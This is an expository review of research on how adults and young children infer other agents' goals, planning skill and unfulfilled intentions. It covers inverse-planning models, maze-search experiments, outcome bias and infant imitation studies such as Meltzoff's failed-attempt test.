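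If people can't imagine more reasoning than they can do themselves, their judgements will reflect their own limits as well as the agent's. In *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations*, Nakahashi and Yamada (2018) describe a robot that must assemble a key from three parts before it can open either an orange door or a green one. The robot has collected some parts, but there was a shorter way to collect the parts for the orange door, so inverse planning favours the green door. The researchers say that people often choose orange because there are too many routes to check.

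The standard model considers every plan $p$ for each goal $g$ and asks how likely the agent's actions $a$ would be under that plan. Nakahashi and Yamada replace this with how easily an observer would think of the plan after seeing the actions:

$$\text{Standard: } P(a \mid g) \propto \sum_p P(a \mid p)\,P(p \mid g) \qquad \text{New: } P(a \mid g) \propto \sum_p P(p \mid a)\,P(p \mid g)$$

In their model, $P(p \mid a)$ is higher when less of the plan's route remains. The observer therefore gives the most weight to plans that the agent could soon finish from its current position, even if the agent's route so far would be a poor one for that plan.

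They tested the model on a task in which an agent collects shapes to make a product. Each shape came in several copies, so the agent could take many routes. After seeing part of the agent's path, 47 adults in Japan rated how likely each of four products was to be the goal. Across nine such tasks, the new model's correlation with their average ratings was 0.92, compared with 0.77 for the standard model. The standard model tended to fit worse when the agent had more kinds of shape left to collect, but the new model did not.

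This pattern is tentative because it comes from only nine tasks. The researchers also designed the tasks so that the two models would favour different products, which makes the models easier to tell apart but doesn't show how often they would disagree in everyday life. The new model fitted most participants better, but some reasoned much as the standard model predicts. This fits the result from the open-ended version of Block Words, where the program that came closest to people's guesses tracked only two possibilities.

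Observers with limited cognitive resources may be using them well. Quillien and Taylor-Davies (2026), in *Factive mindreading reflects the optimal use of limited cognitive resources*, looked for strategies that predict other people's behaviour well without exceeding the observer's computing capacity. They found that the best strategy is often to track which facts the other agent also knows, without representing what the agent believes.

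For example, suppose someone moves a woman's keys from the hall to the kitchen while she is out. An observer using this "factive" strategy registers that she doesn't know where the keys are. An observer using a more elaborate strategy also represents her belief that they are in the hall, and can predict that she will look there. The simpler strategy saves effort but fails when someone's behaviour depends on a false belief. In the researchers' simulations, agents that used it tended to make mistakes in the same cases as non-human primates and young children. Even agents with more sophisticated strategies represented beliefs only when they had to.

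The study is about beliefs and uses simulated agents, so it doesn't show how adults think about planning. But adults might be able to save effort in the same way when they think about someone's planning. An observer could recognize that someone hasn't noticed a locked gate without working out how that person searched for a route.

### The agent's limit or the observer's?

Nakahashi and Yamada attribute the choice of the orange door to the observer's limits. But a person who chooses orange might have seen the shorter way to collect the orange parts and concluded that the robot had missed it. A good fit between a model and people's judgements doesn't show which explanation is right.

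The same problem affects the last-key puzzle. Alanqary and colleagues found that people recognised the goal of an agent that wasted its last key, as a model with a limited planner predicts. But an observer who also planned too shallowly would see nothing wrong with opening the first door, and would give the same answer while assuming that the agent planned well. People usually noticed mistakes in these puzzles when the researchers asked, which makes this explanation less likely. However, the researchers asked after the video had ended, so people may not yet have noticed the mistake when they judged the goal.

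An example with invented numbers shows how closely the two explanations can match. An agent is equally likely to want A or B, and we see it take a particular route. If it wanted B, it would take this route with probability 0.5. If it wanted A, the probability would also be 0.5 if it didn't know about a short cut, but only 0.02 if it did.

Suppose every observer sees the short cut and thinks there is a 60% chance that the agent has missed it. The likelihood of the route under A is then 0.308, and each observer gives A a probability of

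$$\frac{0.308}{0.308 + 0.5} \approx 0.38$$

Now suppose that observers expect good planning, but 74% of them miss the short cut themselves. Those observers give A a probability of 50% and the rest give it 4%, so the average is again 38%. Researchers could not tell the two groups apart from average ratings alone, but individual ratings would cluster around one value in the first group and two in the second.

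A better test would vary both kinds of limit while keeping the agent's path the same. Researchers could describe the agent as either a newcomer or someone who knows every route, and point out the shortcut to only half of the observers. The table shows the average probability of A that each explanation predicts.

| Description of the agent | Short cut pointed out to observers? | If people allow for the agent's limits | If people overlook the short cut themselves |
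|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer | No | 38% | 38% |
| Newcomer | Yes | 38% | 4% |
| Knows every route | No | 4% | 38% |
| Knows every route | Yes | 4% | 4% |

Both explanations could be partly right, in which case the averages would fall in between. The researchers would also need to make clear that nobody had told the agent about the short cut. Asking the observers to plan the same journey would show which of them had found the short cut.

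None of the experiments described so far varied these two factors independently in a test of goal inference. Gates and colleagues changed what observers knew about the agent, but not how much the observers could work out. Berke and colleagues measured the observers' speed and kept the agent the same. Nakahashi and Yamada made some tasks more complex than others, which makes planning harder for both the agent and the observer.

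The study by Agranov and colleagues comes closest to separating people's own reasoning from their beliefs about others, because the undergraduates who faced computers knew exactly how their opponents would choose. If they still failed to choose a number near 31.8, the error probably came from their own reasoning. A study of goal inference could borrow this method by telling observers exactly how far ahead a program searches before it moves. If observers still misjudged the program's goal, a wrong belief about how well it plans could not explain the error.

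## How do people judge how well someone plans?

Observers who allow for an agent's planning skill must first estimate it, and a wrong estimate can lead them to infer the wrong goal. They can judge the plan by whether the agent chose sensibly given what it knew, or judge the outcome by whether the agent reached its goal and how efficiently. The two methods can give opposite answers because a plan's quality doesn't fully determine its outcome.

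### Two corridors

Suppose a prize is at the end of one of two corridors that start from the same place. The left corridor is three steps long and the right one is five. The agent thinks the prize is equally likely to be in either, and can't see it without walking to the end.

If the agent tries the left corridor first, it finds the prize after three steps or, if it has to come back and try the other corridor, after 11. The average is seven steps. If it tries the right corridor first, it takes five steps or 13, an average of nine. It should therefore start on the left. In general, if the left corridor has length $a$ and contains the prize with probability $p$, and the right one has length $b$, the agent should start on the left when

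$$\frac{p}{a} > \frac{1-p}{b}$$

The agent should search the shorter corridor first if both are equally likely to contain the prize, and the likelier one first if both are equally long. If the left corridor has a length of three and the right a length of five, the agent should start on the right only if the probability that the prize is there is above 62.5%.

Now suppose the chances are equal and the prize turns out to be on the right. An agent that starts on the left takes 11 steps, and one that starts on the right takes five. An observer who counts steps will think the second agent planned better, although it made the worse choice and was lucky.

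### Mice in mazes

*Outcome or Strategy?* (Kryven, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) used animated films of a similar problem. A mouse searches a maze for a treat. It knows where the walls are, but the treat is equally likely to be in any square the mouse hasn't seen. These squares stay dark on the screen until the mouse sees them, so viewers can tell what it knows.

The researchers modelled the search as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent can't see the full state of the world and has to act on its beliefs. Kryven (2018), in *Attributed Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis on the same project, gives a formula for the value of a move $a$. With the expectation written out, it is

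$$Q(a, L, X) = X(L')\,\rho + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{a'} Q(a', L', X')\Big]$$

$L$ is the mouse's current square and $L'$ is the one it moves to. $X(L')$ is the probability that the treat is at $L'$, according to the mouse's beliefs $X$, and ρ is the reward for finding it. $X'$ is the mouse's beliefs after it looks around from the new square. The factor γ discounts future rewards. In the two-corridor example, with γ at 0.7 and ρ at 1, starting on the left is worth 0.26 and starting on the right is worth 0.13.

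Some of the mice planned as well as this model allows. Others had one or more of three faults: they chose their moves with Boltzmann noise, gradually forgot which squares were empty, or started with a correct hunch about where the treat was. The hunch imitated luck by sending the mouse towards the treat when nothing it had seen justified going that way.

In the first experiment, 12 people at the University of Waterloo watched 30 films and rated each mouse's intelligence from 1 to 5. Every mouse found its treat in the end.

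| Mouse | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Best plan, treat found quickly | 4.7 |
| Best plan, treat found late | 4.6 |
| Noise | 4.1 |
| Lucky hunch | 3.9 |
| Noise and lucky hunch | 3.5 |
| Noise and forgetting | 3.0 |
| Noise, forgetting and lucky hunch | 2.1 |
| Nearly random and very forgetful | 1.6 |

Mice that planned well got almost the same rating whether or not they were lucky, and mice that followed a lucky hunch were rated lower than mice that planned well. The researchers also ranked the types of mouse by how well each would do on average across many mazes. This ranking correlated with people's ratings at 0.73. The ratings correlated less strongly with the number of moves (−0.42) and the number of revisited squares (−0.49).

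Participants judged forgetful mice harshly. Explored squares stayed visible on the screen, and Kryven suggests that participants probably assumed the mouse could still see them too. If so, they would have seen no excuse for the mouse to recheck an empty room.

### Films that stop before the end

The second experiment, with 30 people recruited online, included films that stopped after the mouse had chosen a room but before it found the treat. Anyone who judges only by outcome should have no reason to rate good choices above poor ones in these films. Participants rated good choices 3.5 on average and poor choices 3.3, but these averages combined people who judged in two different ways. The researchers divided participants into a strategy group of 19 people and a smaller outcome group.

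| Film | Strategy group | Outcome group |
|---|---|---|
| Best plan, treat found quickly | 4.3 | 4.9 |
| Best plan, treat found late | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| Lucky hunch | 4.0 | 4.9 |
| Noise | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| Good choice, film stops early | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| Poor choice, film stops early | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Nearly random and very forgetful | 1.1 | 1.3 |

The outcome group rated a mouse with a lucky hunch as highly as one that planned well and found the treat quickly. Some of the contrast in the table arises because Kryven and colleagues sorted people into groups by how closely their ratings followed path length, revisits and planning quality. But participants also explained in their own words how they had decided. From these explanations, two raters independently classed eight participants as judging by outcome, and all eight were in the outcome group.

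In her thesis, Kryven reanalysed the data using each film's average rating. The overall difference between good and poor choices in the unfinished films was no longer statistically significant, but the difference within the strategy group was significant.

The outcome group may have favoured lucky mice because, as Kryven and colleagues suggest, they credited the mice with an invisible skill, such as a good sense of smell. They would have been partly right, since the program gave mice with a lucky hunch correct information about the treat. Belief in such a skill could also explain their ratings of the unfinished films, because a mouse heading for an unpromising room might have smelled something there. However, participants had been told that every dark square was equally likely to hide the treat.

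### Why some people rely on outcomes

In a later article, *Plans or Outcomes* (2021), Kryven, Ullman and colleagues called the procedure the Maze Search Task and used it in three experiments. They modelled outcome-based judgements using how well the agent had done by the time it reached its goal, and plan-based judgements using how closely its moves matched an ideal planner's. Participants relied on both the outcome and the plan, and still judged the plan when they couldn't see the outcome.

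The weight each person gave to plans and outcomes was related to their capacity for cognitive reflection, which means stopping to check the first answer that comes to mind. The researchers conclude that people judge plans when they have enough context and mental capacity, and otherwise rely on outcomes.

Kryven's thesis reports an experiment of this kind with about 30 people, who answered three reflection questions. One asked how much a coffee costs if a coffee and a sandwich cost $12 together and the sandwich costs $10 more than the coffee. The correct answer is $1, though $2 is tempting.

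Low scorers, who got no more than one question right, rated good planners 0.89 points higher when the planners were lucky. Among middle and high scorers, luck made a difference of less than 0.1 points. For worse planners, luck added 1.02 points among low scorers, 0.57 among middle scorers and 0.2 among high scorers. Of these three differences, only the one among low scorers was statistically significant, but each group had only about ten people, so the experiment can't show that the middle scorers ignored luck.

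In another experiment, 94 people searched 12 mazes themselves and then rated 28 replays of other people's searches. Kryven measured their planning by how often they took the best available step, and their sensitivity to good planning by how much higher they rated the best searches than the others. People who planned better also tended to be better at recognising good planning, with a correlation of 0.54 between the two measures. Those who said they had judged by outcome took the best step slightly less often (84% of the time) than those who said they had judged by plan (87%).

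Inattention could explain some of this correlation. Someone who isn't concentrating will probably search badly and rate good and bad searches similarly. Kryven excluded ten people who failed attention checks, which reduces the problem but may not remove it.

The results are also evidence against the idea that people judge everyone else's planning by the standard of their own. If they did, weaker planners should have rated other weak planners highly in general, but those who judged by outcome did so only when the other planner was lucky. This time, they also rated good planners highly regardless of luck. Kryven suggests that they had learned what good planning looks like by searching the mazes first, but there was no comparison group that skipped the practice.

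### Outcome bias

Outcome bias means letting the result of a decision affect a judgement of the decision's quality when the result is irrelevant to that quality. Baron and Hershey (1988) tested for this bias in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* by giving participants all the information the decision-maker had.

One case described a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. An operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decided to go ahead. Twenty students rated this decision and others like it on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). Their ratings of the physician's decision averaged 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across all the matched cases, success raised the rating by 0.70.

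The researchers asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no and one was unsure, but the seven still gave higher ratings to decisions that turned out well. Four of the eight said they had ignored the outcome, but all four had been influenced by it.

Real physicians may know more than a short description can tell, so another experiment used gambles settled by a fair roulette wheel. In one case, a man turned down a guaranteed $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated his decision 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. The gamble's result affected ratings even when he didn't take it. When he chose the $200, participants rated his decision 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

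In the last experiment, better decisions had worse outcomes. The researchers asked 111 students to imagine that another student was choosing decks of cards for both of them. A red card won each of them $20. One deck was half red, and the other had an unknown proportion of red cards.

In two versions of the story, the other student chose the mystery deck first and then switched to the ordinary one. If every proportion of red cards in the mystery deck was equally likely before the first draw, a winning red card raised the expected proportion from one half to two thirds, so switching was a mistake. A losing black card lowered it to one third, so switching was a good decision.

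Participants reacted in the opposite way. When the student won both times, 13 participants became more willing to let the student make their next choices and 1 became less willing. When the student lost both times, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case with 692 people. Each person saw only one outcome, so nobody could remember an earlier rating and repeat it, as some of the original students had done. People rated the decision 0.77 to 1.10 standard deviations higher after a success than after a failure, compared with 0.21 to 0.53 in the original. This measure is calculated differently for the two designs, so the increase is hard to interpret, but the bias is clear. Even people who said outcomes shouldn't count rated the decision 0.64 standard deviations higher after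 a success.

### When outcomes are fair evidence

Baron and Hershey think it is sometimes reasonable to judge a decision by its outcome. They say an observer who knows only that the outcome was bad can fairly suspect a bad decision, and they give space-shuttle accidents as an example. An outcome can also suggest that the decision-maker knew something the observer didn't.

Bayes' rule shows where the line falls. If $k$ is the agent's skill, $c$ its choice and $o$ the outcome, then

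$$P(k \mid c, o) \propto P(k)\,P(c \mid k)\,P(o \mid c, k)$$

If the observer knows everything the agent knew and has seen what it chose, the outcome provides no further evidence of skill. Chance alone determines what happens after the choice, so the last factor is the same for skilled and unskilled agents and cancels out. But if the agent might have had extra information, such as a smell coming from one corridor, a skilled agent would have made better use of it. The last factor then depends on skill, and success is evidence of skill.

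Outcomes also help an observer judge how well an agent plans when the observer can't see the agent's choice, but they may add nothing when the choice is visible. Suppose two corridors are equally long and the prize is in the left one 70% of the time. A good planner always starts on the left, a poor one tosses a coin to pick a corridor, and the observer initially thinks the agent is equally likely to be either. Seeing the agent start on the left raises the probability that it is a good planner to 67%, whether or not it finds the prize there.

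An observer who learns only that the agent found the prize in the first corridor it tried should raise the probability that the agent is a good planner to 58%. If the agent does this in seven of ten searches, the average for a good planner, the probability is 69%. In this example, the observer learns about as much from ten outcomes as from seeing the agent's choice once.

So it is reasonable for people to judge a stranger by results when they can't follow the plan. Kryven makes a similar case for observers who can see a plan but lack the skill to evaluate it. But this doesn't justify judging the roulette gambler by results, because the observer knew the odds and one win was no evidence of how well the gambler had thought. Participants may have doubted that they had all the relevant information, but Baron and Hershey point out that this would still be a bias unless they had good reason for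 the doubt. Some people in their medical experiments seemed to treat luck as a lasting trait, and one said a good outcome showed that the physician was lucky with decisions.

The most likely explanation is that people learn a rule that usually works and keep using it where it doesn't apply. An observer may therefore underrate a good planner after one unlucky search, and then give too little weight to where that planner goes next when inferring its goal.

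### What preschoolers notice

Young children also judge ability partly by results. In *Who is better?*, Leonard, Bennett-Pierre and Gweon (2019) showed children films of two people building with blocks and asked which was better at it. A screen hid the building process, so the children saw only what each person set out to make, when they finished and what they had made.

| Builders | Children's ages | Chose the more competent builder |
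|---|---|---|
| Same tower, finished in 10 or 15 seconds | 4–5 | 87% |
| One stopped first, with only 3 of 10 blocks stacked | 4–5 | 90% |
| Same time, 10 blocks stacked up or laid in a row | 4–5 | 95% |
| Same time, similar towers made of 10 cubes or 2 long blocks | 4–6 | 55% |

In the second row, children preferred a slower builder who completed the tower to a faster one who didn't, so they weren't just choosing whoever finished first. The 95% in the third row leaves out seven children who gave the wrong answer when asked which tower was better, a question the researchers admit was confusing. Including those children lowers the figure to 74%.

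In the last experiment, the children did no better than guessing, although all 25 adults who saw the films chose the person who had used ten cubes. The children had correctly said that that person's tower was harder to make, but they didn't use this to judge the builders. Six of the seven six-year-olds answered correctly, compared with five of the 13 younger children, which suggests that the ability develops at around age six, but the numbers are very small. The researchers note that young children may understand "better" to mean faster or bigger.

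Other research reviewed by Leonard and colleagues found that children can give too much weight to the result. Yang and Frye (2016) told three- and four-year-olds about a race in which the faster runner tripped over an obstacle and lost. The children expected the slower runner, who had won, to do better in future. In a 1978 study by Nicholls, two children got the same score in mathematics, one by working hard and the other while fooling around. Children under seven thought the hard worker was more able. Children didn't understand until about age 12, as adults do, that getting the same score with less effort suggests more ability.

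These studies are about speed, effort and results, and don't ask children to judge how someone thought. Schleihauf, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *From outcome to process*, studied how 256 people in China and the United States, including children aged four to nine and adults, judge reasoning. Older participants relied more on the process of reasoning and less on its outcome. But when two people had reasoned in the same way, participants of every age still favoured the one who reached the correct belief.

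## When do children understand what someone tried and failed to do?

One-year-olds respond when someone fails, for instance by finishing the job or handing back something the person has dropped. These responses can show whether the children have inferred a goal that the person never reached, even though they can't explain why a doll looked in the wrong container or say which of two people is better at building. Most of these experiments involve a slip, such as missing a target, and very few involve a bad plan.

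### Beads that miss the cup

Meltzoff (1995), in *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, developed the best-known test. Forty 18-month-olds sat one at a time on a parent's lap, across a table from a man with five toys. The laboratory had made the toys specially, so no child could have played with them before. There was one target act for each toy:

- pulling apart a dumbbell made of two wooden cubes and a tube
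- pushing a recessed button with a stick to sound a buzzer
- hanging a nylon loop on a prong
- lowering a string of beads into a cylinder
- fitting a plastic square with a hole in it over a peg

Ten of the children saw the man perform each act three times. Another ten saw him try three times and fail. His hand slipped off the end of the dumbbell, the stick came down beside the button, and the beads fell outside the cylinder. He missed in different directions and showed no sign of failure in his face or words. A third group saw him handle the toys for just as long without attempting the target acts. For example, he pushed the ends of the dumbbell inwards. The last group saw no demonstration. Every child then had 20 seconds with each toy.

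Children who had seen only failures produced the target act in 80% of trials, compared with 76% for children who had seen it done. The rates were 20% after the unrelated handling and 24% with no demonstration. Eight of the ten children who saw failures produced the target act with the first toy, so they didn't need to get used to the game. They were also quick, taking 5.1 seconds on average to produce a target act, compared with 4.0 seconds for children who had seen it done. They struggled only with the plastic square, probably because 18-month-olds lack the dexterity to fit the hole over the peg. Five of the ten managed it, compared with four of the ten who had seen the man succeed.

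In a second experiment, Meltzoff tested whether the movements alone would suggest the goal. Thirty children saw a woman's hands slip off the dumbbell, and another 30 saw a mechanical device do the same after its two arms gripped the ends with pincers and pulled outwards. Both groups watched closely, but 60% of the children pulled the dumbbell apart after seeing the woman and only 10% after seeing the device. Meltzoff concluded that 18-month-olds understand people, but not inanimate objects, in terms of goals and intentions. He left open whether they already think of an intention as a mental state that causes behaviour.

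The comparison used only one toy, and its result has another possible explanation. Children can match an adult's hands to their own more easily than they can match pincers. Meltzoff and Williamson, in a later handbook chapter, describe imitation as a chance for infants to map the similarities between themselves and other people. If the device had too few similarities to the children themselves, they might have failed to copy it for reasons that have little to do with intentions.

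Children respond differently to machines that behave more like people. The review *Social robots in research on social and cognitive development* (2024) reports that infants can identify the goals of a humanoid robot from the age of six and a half months. Itakura and colleagues (2008) showed two-year-olds videos of a robot that tried and failed to do things such as putting beads in a cup. The children completed the robot's failed acts if it had made eye contact with a person. Young children may therefore distinguish things that behave socially from things that don't, rather than people from machines.

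### Learning from the toys

Huang, Heyes and Charman (2002), in *Infants' Behavioral Reenactment of "Failed Attempts"*, argued that children could pass the test without thinking about the adult's goal, through emulation learning or stimulus enhancement. In emulation learning, a child learns what the objects can do, for example that the beads fit inside the cylinder. In stimulus enhancement, the adult's movements draw the child's attention to the parts that matter, and the child then plays with those parts.

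Meltzoff's control groups don't rule out either process. When the man tried and failed, the beads touched the cylinder's rim, but when he handled the toys without attempting anything, he dropped the beads about ten centimetres away. A child who saw the failures therefore saw much more of how the two parts could fit together.

Huang and colleagues made copies of the toys and ran two experiments in London, each with 40 infants in four groups of ten. They added two new demonstrations:

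- **Before and after:** The infant saw the toy in its starting position. The adult then put up a cardboard screen, performed the target act behind it, and took the screen away to show the result, such as the loop hanging on the prong. For the buzzer, the infant only heard the sound.
- **Parts held close:** The adult held the two parts about a centimetre apart for ten seconds, then put them back. The adult neither completed the act nor fumbled it. The dumbbell was already in one piece, so the adult just held it.

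The table shows how often children produced the target act within 20 seconds.

| What the child saw | Meltzoff, 18 months | Huang and colleagues, 19 months | Huang and colleagues, 17 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed act | 76% | 76% | 70% |
| Failed attempts | 80% | 54% | 44% |
| Before and after | – | 48% | 39% |
| Parts held close | – | – | 48% |
| Unrelated handling | 20% | 25% | – |

Children who saw the new demonstrations did about as well as children who saw failed attempts. Huang and colleagues also recorded what each child did first with a toy. In the two experiments, children did the target act first in 60% and 62% of trials after seeing it completed, but in only 32% and 24% after seeing failed attempts. The researchers argued that a child who had worked out the adult's goal should act on it straight away, but children who saw failed attempts seemed to explore the toys first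 and discover the target act along the way.

This is a serious challenge to Meltzoff's interpretation, but it has weaknesses, including the small number of children. In the second experiment, the rate after failed attempts was four percentage points lower than after seeing the parts held close, with a rough 95% confidence interval from 33 points lower to 25 points higher. The experiment could therefore easily have missed a real advantage for failed attempts.

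Equal scores also don't mean that the children were thinking in the same way. The loop hanging on the prong showed some children the result, but those who saw the failures had to get it from somewhere else. The condition with the parts held close is a better test because it doesn't show the result either. But an adult who holds a loop just in front of a prong for ten seconds looks much like someone about to hang it there. Huang and colleagues were aware of this problem and showed each arrangement only once, because repeating it might have made it look like a series of failed attempts.

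The argument about first actions also has a weakness. Knowing what someone wanted doesn't tell a child how to do it, and a child who has never seen the beads go in may need to fumble a little. In the first experiment, when children produced the target act, it was the first thing they did about 60% of the time after failed attempts and about 80% of the time after a completed act. That gap is too small to suggest that the children who saw failed attempts produced the act only by accident.

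The two laboratories' results on copying also differ. Of the ten children in Meltzoff's study who saw unrelated handling, nine copied at least one of the man's odd movements. In London, such movements made up only 6% of first actions. Huang and colleagues saw this low rate as evidence against the idea that children reproduce whatever an adult intends, because the adult had performed the odd movements deliberately. In their view, children mainly reproduce actions that suit the objects.

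Bellagamba and Tomasello (1999), in *Re-enacting intended acts*, had already repeated Meltzoff's test. Huang and colleagues report that the 18-month-olds in that study produced 72% of the target acts after failed attempts and 84% after completed ones. The children did worse when they saw only the result, such as the two halves of the dumbbell lying on the table. This suggests that seeing someone try gives children information that the result alone does not. Huang and colleagues reply that the children who saw only the result never saw the toys in their starting positions, so they had less chance to learn what had changed.

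Meltzoff himself gave another reply, in work he later described with Gopnik and Repacholi (1999). Children who had seen an adult's hands slip off the dumbbell received one that was glued shut, so their own hands slipped off too. Although they had now reproduced the adult's movements exactly, they kept pulling and looked to the adult. These children clearly wanted the dumbbell to come apart, so they weren't just copying movements. But a child who had merely learned that the dumbbell looks as if it should come apart would behave the same way.

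Across the four experiments, the rate after a completed act stayed between 70% and 84%, while the rate after failed attempts ranged from 44% to 80%. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, since Huang and colleagues counted children's near misses separately. It is fairly safe to say that 18-month-olds learn from a failed attempt what could have happened next, but it is much less certain that they also think the adult was trying to produce that outcome.

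The uncertainty matters when researchers use the test to measure social understanding. In *The Understanding of Intentions, Desires and Beliefs in Young Children with Autism*, an experimenter tried and failed three times at each of three acts: dropping beads in a cup, sliding one tube into another and stacking two cups. Children scored a point for each act they completed. They could score high because they understood the experimenter's intentions or because they knew how cups and tubes work. Huang and colleagues make the same point about an earlier study by Aldridge and colleagues (2000), in which autistic children also completed an adult's failed acts.

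### Twelve-month-olds

Bellagamba and Tomasello also tested 12-month-olds, who rarely completed the failed acts. For some years this suggested that the ability develops between 12 and 18 months. *12-Month-Olds Produce Others' Intended but Unfulfilled Acts* (Nielsen, 2009) reported a different result, using new toys designed so that a young infant could easily see what might happen.

The 44 infants, all about a year old, were in four groups. One group saw an adult complete acts with toys, one saw failed attempts, one saw the adult handle the toys in other ways, and one saw no demonstration. Infants who saw failed attempts produced the intended outcome as often as those who saw it completed, and significantly more often than infants in the other two groups.

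The simplest way to reconcile the studies is that 12-month-olds can use a failed attempt if the toy makes the possible outcomes clear, but not if they also have to work out the outcome. An infant who doesn't realise that a loop can hang on a prong has no reason to consider hanging it there as a goal. In inverse planning terms, evidence can favour a goal only if it is already among those the observer is considering.

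But Nielsen's change also strengthens the alternative explanation, because the easier it is to see what a toy does, the less an infant needs to know about the adult. The two control groups show that the toys weren't enough by themselves, but not whether infants would have done just as well after seeing the parts held close together, as infants in London did. The study is also about the same size as the ones it contradicts, with 44 infants in four groups.

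### Accidents and refusals

Other methods avoid some of these problems because the child doesn't have to complete anything. Carpenter, Akhtar and Tomasello (1998) tested whether infants would leave out an action that an adult hadn't meant to perform. Infants aged 14 to 18 months watched an adult perform two actions on an object, and then something interesting happened. The adult said "There!" after some actions and "Woops!" after others. The infants copied almost twice as many of the actions marked as intentional as those marked as accidental.

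*The Early Social Cognition Inventory (ESCI)* (2021) includes a version of this task. The experimenter flaps the lid of a box and says "Whoops!", then presses a purple button and says "There!", and a fish appears. Children score a point if they press the button and leave the lid alone.

Because both actions come before the fish, the child can't choose between them by the result. The box also allows both actions, which answers part of the objection about toys. But an infant may have learned that "whoops" follows things people don't repeat, without thinking about what the person meant to do. The child also only has to ignore the accident to pass, whereas in Meltzoff's test the child has to supply the missing outcome.

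Behne, Carpenter and colleagues (2005) studied how infants react when they don't get a toy. A woman handed toys to the infant across a table, but in some trials the infant didn't receive one. In some of these she was unwilling to give it, and teased the infant with it or played with it herself. In others she was unable to, for instance because she accidentally dropped it.

Infants aged 9, 12 and 18 months were more impatient when the woman was unwilling to hand over the toy than when she tried and failed, reaching for it more or looking away. Six-month-olds reacted in much the same way to both. The infants didn't imitate anything, so the result is harder to explain by their knowledge of what objects can do. However, teasing and dropping look different, and infants could have learned from experience that adults who fumble usually hand things over in the end.

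Chimpanzees make a similar distinction. In *'Unwilling' versus 'unable'*, Call, Hare and colleagues (2004) tested them with a person who either would not or could not give them food. Without any training, the chimpanzees produced more behaviours towards the person who was unwilling, and left the testing area sooner than when the person was unable.

According to Herrmann's (2006) summary of the evidence, apes can tell purposeful actions from accidental ones, understand what a failed attempt was aimed at, and distinguish people who are unwilling to do something from people who are unable to. Human infants do the same from somewhere between 9 and 15 months. Such findings led Tomasello, Carpenter and colleagues (2005) to change their theory in *Understanding and sharing intentions*. They reasoned that if other primates also understand intentional action, this understanding can't fully explain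 human culture, and proposed that humans are special in how they share intentions with one another.

### Reaches that fall short

To study infants too young for these tasks, researchers measure how long they look at events. Infants see the same event repeatedly until they lose interest, and then see a changed version of it. They usually look longer at what they find new or unexpected. Woodward (1998) used this method with six-month-olds who had watched a hand reach for one of two toys. After the toys swapped places, the infants looked longer when the hand took the other toy than when it moved along a new path to take the same one. They seemed to have noticed which toy the hand was reaching for, and not just where it moved.

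A failed reach is harder to interpret because the person never touches the object. Brandone and Wellman (2009), in *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, studied failed reaches with a method based on detours. Suppose a man reaches over a barrier for a ball, and someone then removes the barrier. An observer who knows that he wants the ball should expect him to reach straight for it, while one who has noticed only the movement should expect the same arc as before.

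At 10 and 12 months, infants recognised the man's goal whether he got the ball or tried and failed. At eight months, they recognised it only when he succeeded. This suggests that infants understand successful actions a couple of months before they understand failed ones.

Hamlin, Newman and Wynn (2009), by contrast, found that eight-month-olds did infer an unfulfilled goal, even though the physical evidence for it was ambiguous. Their events were different from a reach over a barrier, so both studies can be right. An eight-month-old may understand some failures and not others, depending on how clear the target is and how familiar the action is.

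Looking times reveal abilities at a much younger age than imitation does, but they are weaker evidence. An infant who looks longer at one event than another has told them apart, but researchers have to infer why. To complete an act that they saw someone fail at, infants must turn what they saw into an action of their own.

Older infants can also use a failed reach to understand what happens next. *What Does It Take for an Infant to Learn* describes an experiment with 70 infants aged 16 months, in five groups of 14. A toy car had rolled out of an adult's reach, and she used a rake to pull it back. Infants this age usually can't work out how to do this if there is a gap between the rake and the toy. Some of the infants first saw the adult stretch towards the car and say, "I can't get it," before she picked up the rake.

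These infants learned from the demonstration, while those who saw only the rake in use generally didn't. The researchers found that a demonstration alone starts to help only at about 18 months. Infants apparently learned what the rake was for by seeing the failed attempt. The attempt came with a spoken complaint, so they weren't relying on the movement alone, though few could have understood much of the sentence.

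### Helping after a failure

To help someone, a child has to know what the person wants and how to bring it about. Warneken and Tomasello (2006) gave 24 infants aged 18 months ten chances to help a man they hardly knew. In one task, he dropped a clothes peg and couldn't reach it. In another, he walked into the doors of a cabinet because his hands were full. In control trials, he threw the peg down on purpose or bumped into the cabinet while trying to do something else. Nearly all the infants helped at least once, usually within seconds and before he asked. In six of the ten tasks, they helped significantly more often than in the control trials.

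The controls matter because infants like picking things up and opening doors. If they handed over a peg whenever one was on the floor, they would have done it just as often after he threw it down. Three young chimpanzees in the study also fetched objects he couldn't reach, but didn't reliably help in the other kinds of task.

*Scaling of Early Social Cognitive Skills in Typically Developing Infants and Children* (2020) reports that infants help someone with an out-of-reach object at 14 months and complete a failed act at 18 months. Helping with an out-of-reach object is easier because the person's outstretched arm points to what they need.

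Children also seem to care whether someone's goal is met. According to *A construct divided*, a review of research on helping, eight-month-olds expect people to look pleased when they have reached a goal. By age two, children show signs of physical arousal when they see someone's goal left incomplete. The arousal falls once the person gets help, whether from the child or from someone else.

The same review describes studies in which infants watched a character try and fail to get up a hill. A second character then pushed it up and a third pushed it down, and infants preferred the helper. A large replication did not find this preference. As part of the ManyBabies project, Lucca and colleagues (2025) tested 1,018 infants aged five and a half to ten and a half months in 37 laboratories, and included 567 in the analysis. Of those who saw the climber, 49% chose the helper, which is no better than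 chance.

Despite this result, infants may still have understood what the climber wanted. They may not have preferred the character who helped, or may have been too young to connect the helping with the goal. But the result removes one reason to think that infants under a year old understand a failed attempt. It is also a reason for caution about the rest of this research, most of which relies on groups of 10 to 30 children. Laboratories have repeated Meltzoff's test many times, but none of the replications described here is nearly as large as the ManyBabies study.

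### Near misses

The failures in these experiments are similar in that the target is in full view, the person moves towards it, and something goes wrong in the last few centimetres. An observer can learn a lot from this pattern without a theory of how the person plans.

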